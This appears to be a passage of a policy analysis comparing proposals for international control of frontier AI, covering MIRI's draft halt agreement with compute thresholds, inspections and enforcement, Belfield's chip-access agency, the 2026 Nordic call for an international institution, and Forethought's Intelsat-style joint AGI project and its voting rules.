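Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit. On Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, those chips would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

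The agreement would have banned training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models more capable with the same amount of computing. They kept the same training thresholds in the version published in conference proceedings in 2026.

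A developer who wants to train a model between the two main thresholds must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations the training will use. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. In the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a run counted as approved if the inspectorate did not respond within 30 days. The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 operations, if neither Council member objects.

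Members would have 120 days to find every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think authorities could register sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth. But they expect clusters near the limit to take until the second year, so many members would probably miss the deadline even if they tried to meet it.

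A government could try to evade the limit by spreading its chips out. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s would hold about 1,000 chips and cost about $31 million. In one building, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days. Scattered clusters would be slower, though distributed training is improving. The agreement forbids members to split up chips to avoid monitoring and restricts research into training methods that would make splitting them up worthwhile.

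Military and intelligence data centres are a weaker point because inspectors might get less access to them and rely more on automated checks. That may be the only way to persuade either government to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

### The ban on research

Limits on computing weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the 16 unmonitored chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years now. After a little over four years, a developer could match today's forbidden run with fewer than 10^22 operations, an amount nobody monitors. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about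 sevenfold.

Members would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as discovering drugs.

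To enforce this, governments would have to track people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI undetected. In the earlier example, a secret known to 20 people had only an 18% chance of coming out within a year, which is too low to deter cheating when there is a real chance of breakout.

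Someone who finds a better training method will usually want to try it on many chips, and inspectors who read the code for a monitored run would notice a technique that was not on the approved list. But this check would not catch a method that needs only a few chips, which would be the most dangerous kind of discovery.

Finished models could also do the forbidden research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement is now more than a year old. If it no longer holds, inspectors would have to check what people use AI for as well as what they train, which is much harder and more intrusive.

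The legal obstacles are serious too. The United States already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, and a ban on AI research would affect many more people.

The ban might also be unfair to China. If it stopped Chinese companies from improving their chip factories, it would preserve the lead of Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer for as long as the halt lasted. Beijing would probably demand something in return, such as access to foreign chips or machinery.

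Dropping the research ban would make the agreement much easier to sign, but the training thresholds might then be useful for only a few years. Members could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A halt without a research ban might still be worthwhile if a few years were enough to make AI safe, but Scher and colleagues think nobody should count on this.

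### Following one suspected violation

If an engineer in Canada tells the Technical Body that a warehouse there contains 2,000 undeclared H100s, Canada must not punish her, and other members must offer her asylum. The Body passes her information to the United States and China because it is not allowed to withhold anything from them.

The United States then raises its concern with Canada, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, though in principle it could ask for one straight away. Both Council members have to agree to the inspection. Canada then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials from another member can watch the warehouse and search anyone who leaves. Canada and the United States must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept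 more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

Inspectors would arrive after six days at the earliest, with five days allowed for an explanation and one for access. 2,000 H100s need about the same time to perform 10^24 operations, so the forbidden run might be finishing when the inspectors arrived. That would probably not be a disaster, since the largest existing models took far more computing, and the same chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26. The low threshold therefore gives the coalition time to respond, although nobody knows how much.

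If the inspectors find evidence of training, the Council decides whether Canada has broken the agreement. It can require closer monitoring, make Canada give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

A member can also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a member that misused force.

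This procedure would fail if the warehouse were in China. The Council could not order an inspection without China's consent, because the draft has no rule that a suspected country must abstain. China could also veto a finding that it had violated the agreement. The United States could still act alone, but it would be attacking a nuclear power, and China would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an air strike on its territory. China would face the same problem if the warehouse were in Nevada. The Council can therefore enforce the agreement against Canada but not against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

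Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A similar rule would let either the United States or China order an inspection of the other. The accused country might still refuse to admit inspectors, but everyone would know it had refused.

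### Why the two countries verify in parallel

Since neither country could force an inspection through the Council, each would rely heavily on its own intelligence services. The agreement allows for this by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort and receive all the information the Technical Body has. Members also promise not to interfere with or hide activities from each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

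Scher and colleagues think both governments would insist on judging the evidence themselves. They also point out that no international body has ever had intelligence capabilities as strong as this agreement would need, while the United States and China already have large intelligence services and strong reasons to watch for a rival's superintelligence project.

The second effort helps mainly when the violation is in a third country. American and Chinese analysts could both notice a hidden data centre in Canada, and one service might catch what the other missed. But when the United States or China is the violator, only the other has a strong interest in exposing it, so these cases, which matter most, still get only one independent check.

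The Technical Body would mainly do the work the two countries need to do together. It would keep the register of chips, receive declarations, maintain the list of approved training methods and run a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It would also coordinate inspections, test new models to see whether the thresholds were still low enough, and develop better monitoring equipment. If the two governments disagreed about whether a member had cheated, they would have the same records to consult.

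This arrangement is less attractive to other members. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors from two foreign powers whose companies compete with it. Under the earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the inspectorate would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later version gives Washington and Beijing more reassurance but requires other members to trust them.

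Abecassis, one of the four authors, thinks of the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The American-Soviet alliance against Germany, one such coalition, worked while both governments feared Germany more than each other, but little of it was left by the time of the Baruch Plan.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, it must either send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves or permanently disable them. After leaving, it is still subject to Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

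These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal, and they might work against a country that depends on American or Chinese trade. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying, because either would have to shut down nearly all its AI services and give up some of its most valuable factories after its government had decided that staying in the agreement was too dangerous.

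A superpower that left the agreement and kept its chips could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at a single site with 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place shortens the time others have to respond. They think that destroying all the chips and the factories that make them could extend this time to a decade or more, but they reject this option because people would lose the use of existing AI.

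MIRI's paper mentions stronger ways to discourage withdrawal, including switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips and placing important data centres in third countries. The draft agreement relies on milder deterrence. The United States and China would each be deterred by the fear that, if it withdrew, the other would also start racing to build superintelligence.

### Countries that never join

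Some critics object that a halt would let a less cautious country build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if the US and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

MIRI replies that a coalition could deter, detect and disrupt a project outside its borders. Only members could buy AI chips and the equipment to make them. Non-members could rent computing from members' data centres, but inspectors would monitor how they used it. Members would share intelligence about suspicious projects and respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of chips. A researcher who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to work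 on safer projects.

This reply depends on the assumption that non-members cannot make their own chips. MIRI argues that copying the supply chain is extremely difficult. Besides replacing Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a country would need a source of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Taiwan would have to cooperate, though it might not sign the agreement. It already cooperates in this way with the IAEA, whose inspectors it admits under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

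MIRI acknowledges that China is trying to copy every step, but describes its progress as slow. It thinks advanced production elsewhere would be "virtually impossible" if China and America's close allies all joined. That seems plausible for the next few years, though it is MIRI's judgement and not the result of a detailed study.

The argument is less convincing for a halt as long as the one proposed. If a country could build the necessary infrastructure from nothing in a decade or more, as Scher and colleagues suggest, it would have time to do so during a halt of several decades. An outsider might not need the best chips either. If its chips were a tenth as fast as an H100, 100,000 of them would match the computing power of 10,000 H100s, and could reach 10^26 operations in about four months if they worked together as efficiently. The coalition would probably find such a data centre, because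 it would use a lot of electricity and be hard to hide. But the coalition's export controls would already have failed, and it would have to rely on sanctions or force.

Chips that non-members already own are a more immediate problem. MIRI expects them to wear out or become obsolete, so the danger should be greatest in the first few years. It therefore thinks countries with very large numbers of chips must join, under economic pressure if necessary.

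MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments have dealt with countries that sought forbidden technology, but neither is reassuring. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the attacks on Iran ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. The nuclear non-proliferation system has survived several such failures, whereas MIRI believes a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. Force would also be much more dangerous against a nuclear-armed non-member, which would not have promised to accept it peacefully.

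The reply is strongest against a country with few chips and no chip industry, and weakest against China if it has built its own chip supply chain and decides to leave the agreement.

### When the two members disagree, or agree too easily

If the United States and China disagree, the Council does nothing. The effect of this depends on the decision.

| Proposal | What happens without consensus |
|---|---|
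| Approve a training run above 10^22 operations | The run cannot start |
| Transfer chipmaking equipment to another member | The transfer cannot go ahead |
| Raise a training threshold | The old threshold stays |
| Lower a training threshold | The old threshold returns after any 30-day emergency change |
| Inspect a suspected site | No challenge inspection takes place |
| Find that a member has cheated | The Council imposes no penalty |
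| Adopt a budget or appoint a Director-General | The Technical Body has no new budget or no permanent head |

A quarrel would therefore leave honest developers restricted while stopping the Council from catching cheats. A threshold left unchanged would also become weaker each year if algorithms kept improving. A government that wanted the agreement to fail could stay in it and refuse to approve inspections and budgets until its rival gave up.

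Both governments might instead want to relax the limits. Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure, but that protection is weak with only two members. Both leaders might face the same lobbying from AI companies, or both might decide the danger had been exaggerated. They could then raise the training threshold together, and no other member could stop them. They could also approve exceptions for their own companies while still denying chips to countries outside the coalition. Other governments would have reason to worry about this before joining.

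A Council with more members would be less likely to relax restrictions hastily. If each member independently had a 20% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass 64% of the time with two members but only 33% with five. The same arithmetic applies to inspections, so a larger Council would also find it harder to police the agreement. The 15-seat council in the earlier version could have avoided deadlock by majority vote, but the United States or China could then have been outvoted, so both might have refused to join.

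Different voting rules for different decisions would be better. Either member could order an inspection or lower a threshold by itself, but raising a threshold would need the consent of every member, including some countries with no AI companies to protect. A government might abuse the power to act alone to hold back its rival's industry, so any restriction that only one member supported would probably need an expiry date.

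## An "IAEA for AI" that rewards members with access to chips

Haydn Belfield's paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), written at the University of Cambridge, proposes an international AI agency whose rules would be enforced mainly through trade. Only countries that supervised their AI companies properly could buy the best chips. MIRI's draft agreement would instead use sanctions, and if necessary force, to stop countries outside it from building superintelligence. Belfield does not want to halt AI, and his agency would promote advanced AI as well as police it, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power.

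### How the parts support each other

Each country would begin by regulating its own companies. A company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to tell its government beforehand, report its large data centres, explain how it protected the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests. These duties would become stricter over time: a company might have to argue in writing that a training run was acceptably safe, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run before it started and each model before its release. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be large enough to matter.

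An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into shared standards and check that members applied them. It could grow out of the regular AI summits and the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which test models. At first it might only check that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it could monitor chips remotely and send inspectors to the largest data centres, where they would examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. An organisation proposed in 2023 would certify whole countries, while Belfield's agency could also examine individual companies and sites itself.

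Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. A country that later met the standards could buy the chips again. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only if IAEA safeguards cover it.

Each part would be weaker without the others. Safety rules cost companies money, so a government might relax them to attract business unless it could see that other governments were keeping theirs. The agency would provide that evidence but has no penalty of its own. The chip agreement supplies the penalty, and needs the agency to establish who deserves it. (Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together.)

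### Joining, cheating and leaving

| Choice | What the state gains | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | The newest chips, and evidence about other members | Its companies face tests and inspections |
| Join and cheat | The newest chips, and freedom to train in secret | Its supply of chips, if inspectors catch it |
| Leave | Freedom from the rules, with the chips it already has | All later generations of chips |
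| Never join | Freedom from the rules | It must make, smuggle or rent its chips |

The loss of supply matters because, as Belfield argues, new generations of advanced chips soon make older ones obsolete, so a country cannot usefully stockpile them. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and he thinks a run 10,000 times larger will be possible by 2030, which implies growth of about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a country that left the agreement level with the leaders and bought no more chips would face rivals using about 14 times as much computing after two years.

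That country could still become more dangerous as it fell behind. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year, as MIRI assumes in its draft, the country's existing chips could do after two years what would have taken nine times as many when it left. Belfield mentions chips that stop working without regular approval from another party, which would let suppliers disable chips they had already sold.

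Rewarding members with access to chips therefore suits Belfield's aim better than MIRI's. Members of Belfield's agreement would keep needing new chips because the leading models would keep improving. Under MIRI's halt, the leading models would stop improving, so a country that left could overtake them with the chips it already had.

The earlier breakout condition roughly shows how much chip access would help. With a 30% chance of breakout per year, inspectors needed a detection rate, q, of 0.57 to deter cheating. Suppose chip access is worth A per year to a member, a cheating member keeps its access until it is caught, and a state that wins outright no longer needs access. Then R and T both rise by A, while P and W stay the same.

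| Yearly value of chip access (A) | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.31 |

For scale, mutual restraint is worth 2 a year more than racing in this example. The reward helps, but the agreement still needs good inspectors. If a member learned to make half the chips it needed, A might fall from 1 to 0.5, and q would have to rise from 0.42 to 0.49. Doubts about the penalty have a similar effect. If A is 1 but suppliers have only an even chance of cutting off a member caught cheating, q has to be 0.47.

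A member could also cheat by passing chips to a country outside the agreement. Belfield proposes recording every transfer in a register and holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, so that each company in the chain has a reason to check its buyers. He thinks the register could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

### China's own chips and American controls

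Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, away from an independent supply of advanced chips, and Bessent's more recent estimate is similar. But China does not have to match Nvidia to weaken the incentive.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His estimate covers only one company and is well over a year old, and China has had strong reason to expand production since. If each of those 200,000 chips did half the work of an H100, together they would match 100,000 H100s, which on MIRI's assumptions could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. They would need about 66 years for the run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Belfield thinks possible by 2030. Denying China foreign chips can therefore keep it from leading, but probably cannot stop it from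 training models large enough to fall under Belfield's rules.

American policy has also left the agreement with little chip access to withdraw from China as a penalty. Washington now restricts even the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, and Nvidia no longer sells them the H200. With sales already cut off, the United States can only offer to resume them in return for compliance.

Access to chips might be very valuable to China, but the United States seems unlikely to offer it. The agreement would reward China for developing AI safely, whereas US export controls exist to keep Chinese AI weaker, however safely Chinese companies develop it. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president may not be able to promise access without its consent.

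Belfield expects that the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, citing the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the export controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. An agency of allies would be easier to start, and it might keep careless actors in many countries from getting advanced AI. But it would offer no reward to China, whose AI projects worry its members most. Belfield also warns against holding democracies back with safeguards that others ignore.

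Even if China joined, the incentive might not last, because China could use its years of compliance to build its own chip supply. Generous sales would weaken its motive to do so, as Trump argues, but only if the sales were very reliable. But the more reliable they are, the less credible the threat to stop them becomes.

### Cutting off a large customer

Nuclear trade is a discouraging precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed that countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers could buy reactors and fuel only if they put all their nuclear work under IAEA safeguards. India refused, and tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India anyway, because the United States wanted it as a partner and several members hoped to sell it reactors. India kept its nuclear weapons but opened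 more civilian plants to inspectors in return, so the rule had some effect.

Chip exporters would face the same temptation. Refusing a sale costs particular companies money immediately, while everyone shares the resulting safety, including countries that keep selling. Belfield's best answer is that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that the nuclear suppliers control. If nobody else can supply the customer, an exporter that refuses does not lose the sale to a competitor.

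This makes a cut-off easier to carry out, but it also leaves the decision largely to Washington. The United States has refused to sell to a rival, but refusing a rich partner because it failed an audit would be much harder. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that lacked effective AI regulation when he wrote and might resent limits on their supply. Exporters would probably be more willing to act if the penalty began small, such as a cut to a country's quota for every month it kept inspectors out.

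### Who certifies members, and who pays

Whoever decides that a country has complied also decides whether it gets chips. If the exporters keep this power, the United States could rule against a commercial competitor while approving a friendly country. If a board like the IAEA's decides by majority, the United States might have to sell chips to a country it distrusts, and it would probably refuse to join. The exporters could accept the board's findings but reserve the right to refuse sales for security reasons. But then a country could comply fully and still get no chips.

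Funding would be a smaller problem. If the agency copied the IAEA's scale of payments but China stayed out, the American share would rise from 25% to about 31%, and late American payments would do even more damage. A fee on chips would avoid this. Charging $100 on each of five million chips would raise $500 million, roughly the IAEA's regular budget, and add about 0.3% to the price of an H100. But the agency would lose income whenever it recommended stopping sales.

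### Relying on national regulators

The agency would get much of its information from national regulators, so a regulator that misled it could defeat the scheme. In China, the Communist Party can overrule any regulator. Local officials, whose careers depend partly on economic growth, may protect a company that brings investment and prestige to their province. The company may also know far more about its models than the people checking them. A regulator could gradually stop enforcing the rules, first overlooking a late report and then accepting an incomplete test. After a few years, it could not reveal what had happened without admitting that it had helped hide it.

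China's campaign against air pollution followed this pattern. After 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. Members of an AI agreement could ask China to use central inspectors in the same way. These inspectors might work well against a company or province that was deceiving Beijing, but they would not help if Beijing itself had decided to cheat.

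Some treaty proposals would require each country's regulator to be independent of politicians, which China's political system does not allow. A more realistic demand could be modeled on China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators work within Party-led ministries but are technically competent, and IAEA inspectors visit some of the plants. An AI agreement could likewise require Chinese regulators to show outsiders their evidence and let them repeat the measurements.

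This is a good reply to the claim that no Chinese regulator could be trusted, but nuclear inspections were easy for China to accept. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian plants to open to inspectors, and it has no need to build bombs secretly in them. AI inspectors would ask to see the projects on which China's future power may depend.

American regulators have weaknesses of their own. A 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Belfield's paper built on that requirement. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, four months after the paper's date. A foreign government would have to wonder whether any later American rule would survive the next election, and whether American officials knew enough to supervise the companies. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of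 the safety approval for the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft better. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Courts and whistleblowers make American cheating easier to expose, but they are much less useful against a secret military project.

The chip penalty might even encourage regulators to hide violations, because reporting one company's secret training run could cut off the whole country's chips. If a regulator finds 80% of violations but reports only half of them, the agency learns of 40%, slightly less than the 42% needed when chip access is worth 1. A better rule would punish only the company when its own government reports the violation, and keep the national cut-off for governments that conceal one.

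### The September 2026 call for an international institution

Several governments now want to explore something like Belfield's agency, though not his chip agreement. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability. It also calls for companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

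Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026) reported that 30 countries and the Commission supported the call by 22 October. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

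Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb said he would personally prefer a UN body, but he left its form open to avoid losing governments wary of the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) adds that he hopes the United States and China will join, and that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown.

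Belfield's chip agreement depends on five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Of these, only the Netherlands signed the call at its launch. The other signatories mostly buy their chips from abroad, so they could set up an agency that tested models and shared reports, but they could not decide who received chips. Some might not want to, because they called for stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and a chip agreement would by design widen it for non-members.

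The next steps have been modest. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October, and experts from interested countries are due to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* quotes him saying this would "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework". It would also be an easy way to find out whether governments report embarrassing failures honestly.

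Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed that countries recognise each other's safety evaluations, Sabah reported. This would spare companies from repeating tests in every country. It would also let a company take its model to the most lenient regulator, so one captured regulator could weaken the rules for everyone.

France held its own online meeting on 9 November. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This brought in American companies whose government had stayed out of the September call, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

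Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already use existing laws, including those against hacking, to hold AI companies liable. He is right that governments need not wait, and Belfield's design also begins with national rules. But enforcing existing laws would not reveal to the United States or China what the other was training.

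## Joint ownership by shares: "Intelsat for AGI"

Belfield's agency would supervise the companies that build advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of governments should instead own the only project allowed to build it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence, whereas MIRI's halt would keep anyone from building superintelligence.

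The monopoly is meant to make pauses possible, since a developer with no close rival could stop for a few months while researchers checked whether a new system was safe. Shared ownership is supposed to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. These aims conflict in practice because the plan needs the United States, which the author expects to refuse to join unless it keeps most of the control. The compromise is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s.

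### Who owns the project, and who pays

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope of making it easier for China to join later. Other countries and companies could buy shares.

| Shareholder | Share |
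|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Countries in good standing would together get 10% of the shares free, so the other shareholders would have to cover the cost of those. If investors bought all the remaining shares, the United States would pay 52/90 of the total, or about 58%. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would then pay about $578 billion, and the other eight founders would pay about $167 billion between them. Unlike the IAEA's members, the founders would receive profits in return, but the author concedes that $1 trillion might be politically difficult to raise.

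The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Its training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty attached to the proposal, a developer would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 operations, and would have to accept checks that its model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

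This limit is 1,000 times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement. On MIRI's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to reach it, and private companies could train models with 50 times the computing used for GPT-4. Ordinary commercial AI could therefore continue for a while. But if the operations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the project would have to cut the limit to about 10^26 after two years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

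### Who can outvote the United States

Countries with more than 1% of the investment would each have a seat on a board of governors and vote according to their shares. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% share.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, constraining the values it follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of them, because the other shareholders have at most 48%. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a decision. The other eight founders have 15 points, so all nine together would exceed the threshold by a third of a point.

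But companies could own shares that carry no votes. If they held the whole 23%, and major decisions needed two-thirds of the remaining votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass those decisions alone. The United States could also do this before any of the 23% had been sold, unless unsold shares counted against it. The proposal is also unclear about whether non-members could vote with their free shares.

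| Which shares carry votes | American share of the votes | Extra points it needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except half of the 23%, which companies hold | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| All except the 23%, which companies hold | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | None |

If the free shares did carry votes, other countries would need to buy only slightly more than one of the 23 points to bring the United States below two-thirds. The United States could then get back to two-thirds with the support of one small ally.

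The remaining check is that, according to the summary of the proposal, a major decision also needs the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. That would be a real constraint, though all eight work closely with the United States on defence and might find it hard to refuse.

The draft treaty omits this rule. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could therefore amend the treaty, change the constraints on the AI's values and decide which countries were in good standing without any other country's consent. The omission may be an oversight in a draft described as work in progress, but negotiators would have to correct it for the allies to have any reliable say.

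Some important choices may not count as major. The draft's list does not mention approving a training run outside the project or changing the 10^27 limit, so the United States could apparently let its own companies exceed the limit while refusing everyone else.

The real Intelsat had a better rule, set out in the text that governments signed in 1964 and Her Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The United States had 61% of the votes at signing. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore always needed other countries' support for these decisions, however many shares carried no votes. If members had not agreed after 60 days,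 the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5% of the votes, so they and the United States could then overrule the Europeans.

(Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the shares listed in the agreement add up to 100 only if it was 61.)

### What countries outside the project would get

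A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member. It would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models and could trade in products developed with AI. It would also get free shares, a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair portion of any resources that AI made newly valuable. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

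The project would divide half of the free 10% equally among countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, the equal part would give each of them about 0.026%. India would have about 0.9% in total, so even the world's most populous country would fall short of the 1% required for a seat on the board.

This is a good offer for a country with no AI industry, which would give up only what it could not do anyway. It is much less attractive to China, which would have to stop its own frontier training in return for about 0.9% of the shares, limited access to models and a promise to respect its sovereignty. China could join and buy more shares, but a two-thirds vote could keep it out. The promise would matter most once the member countries owned superintelligence, and no outsider could enforce it against them then. Katzke and Futerman's warning that China or Russia might attack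 an American project before it was finished also applies to this project.

The proposal does not describe the inspectors who would check that countries deserved their good standing. It would need something like the chip register and site visits that other designs rely on. Removing a country's good standing would be a major decision, so the United States could protect a friendly government that had broken the rules.

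### If the United States seized the project

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Once the project had built AGI, the United States could take over the data centres on its soil and shut its partners out. Better inspection would not deter this, because everyone would see the takeover even without inspection. The United States would decide based on its chance of success.

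The payoffs from the earlier examples give a rough idea of the temptation. Cooperation was worth 3 a year, a race after the agreement collapsed was worth 1, and winning outright was worth 10. Let s be the chance that a seizure succeeds, and suppose that failure leads to a race. Seizing the project then pays when:

10s + 1(1 − s) > 3

This holds when s is above about 0.22. If the project were worth 6 a year to the United States, because it brings profits and control over ordinary decisions, s would have to exceed about 0.56. A large American share might therefore help hold the project together, even though it weakens the allies' influence.

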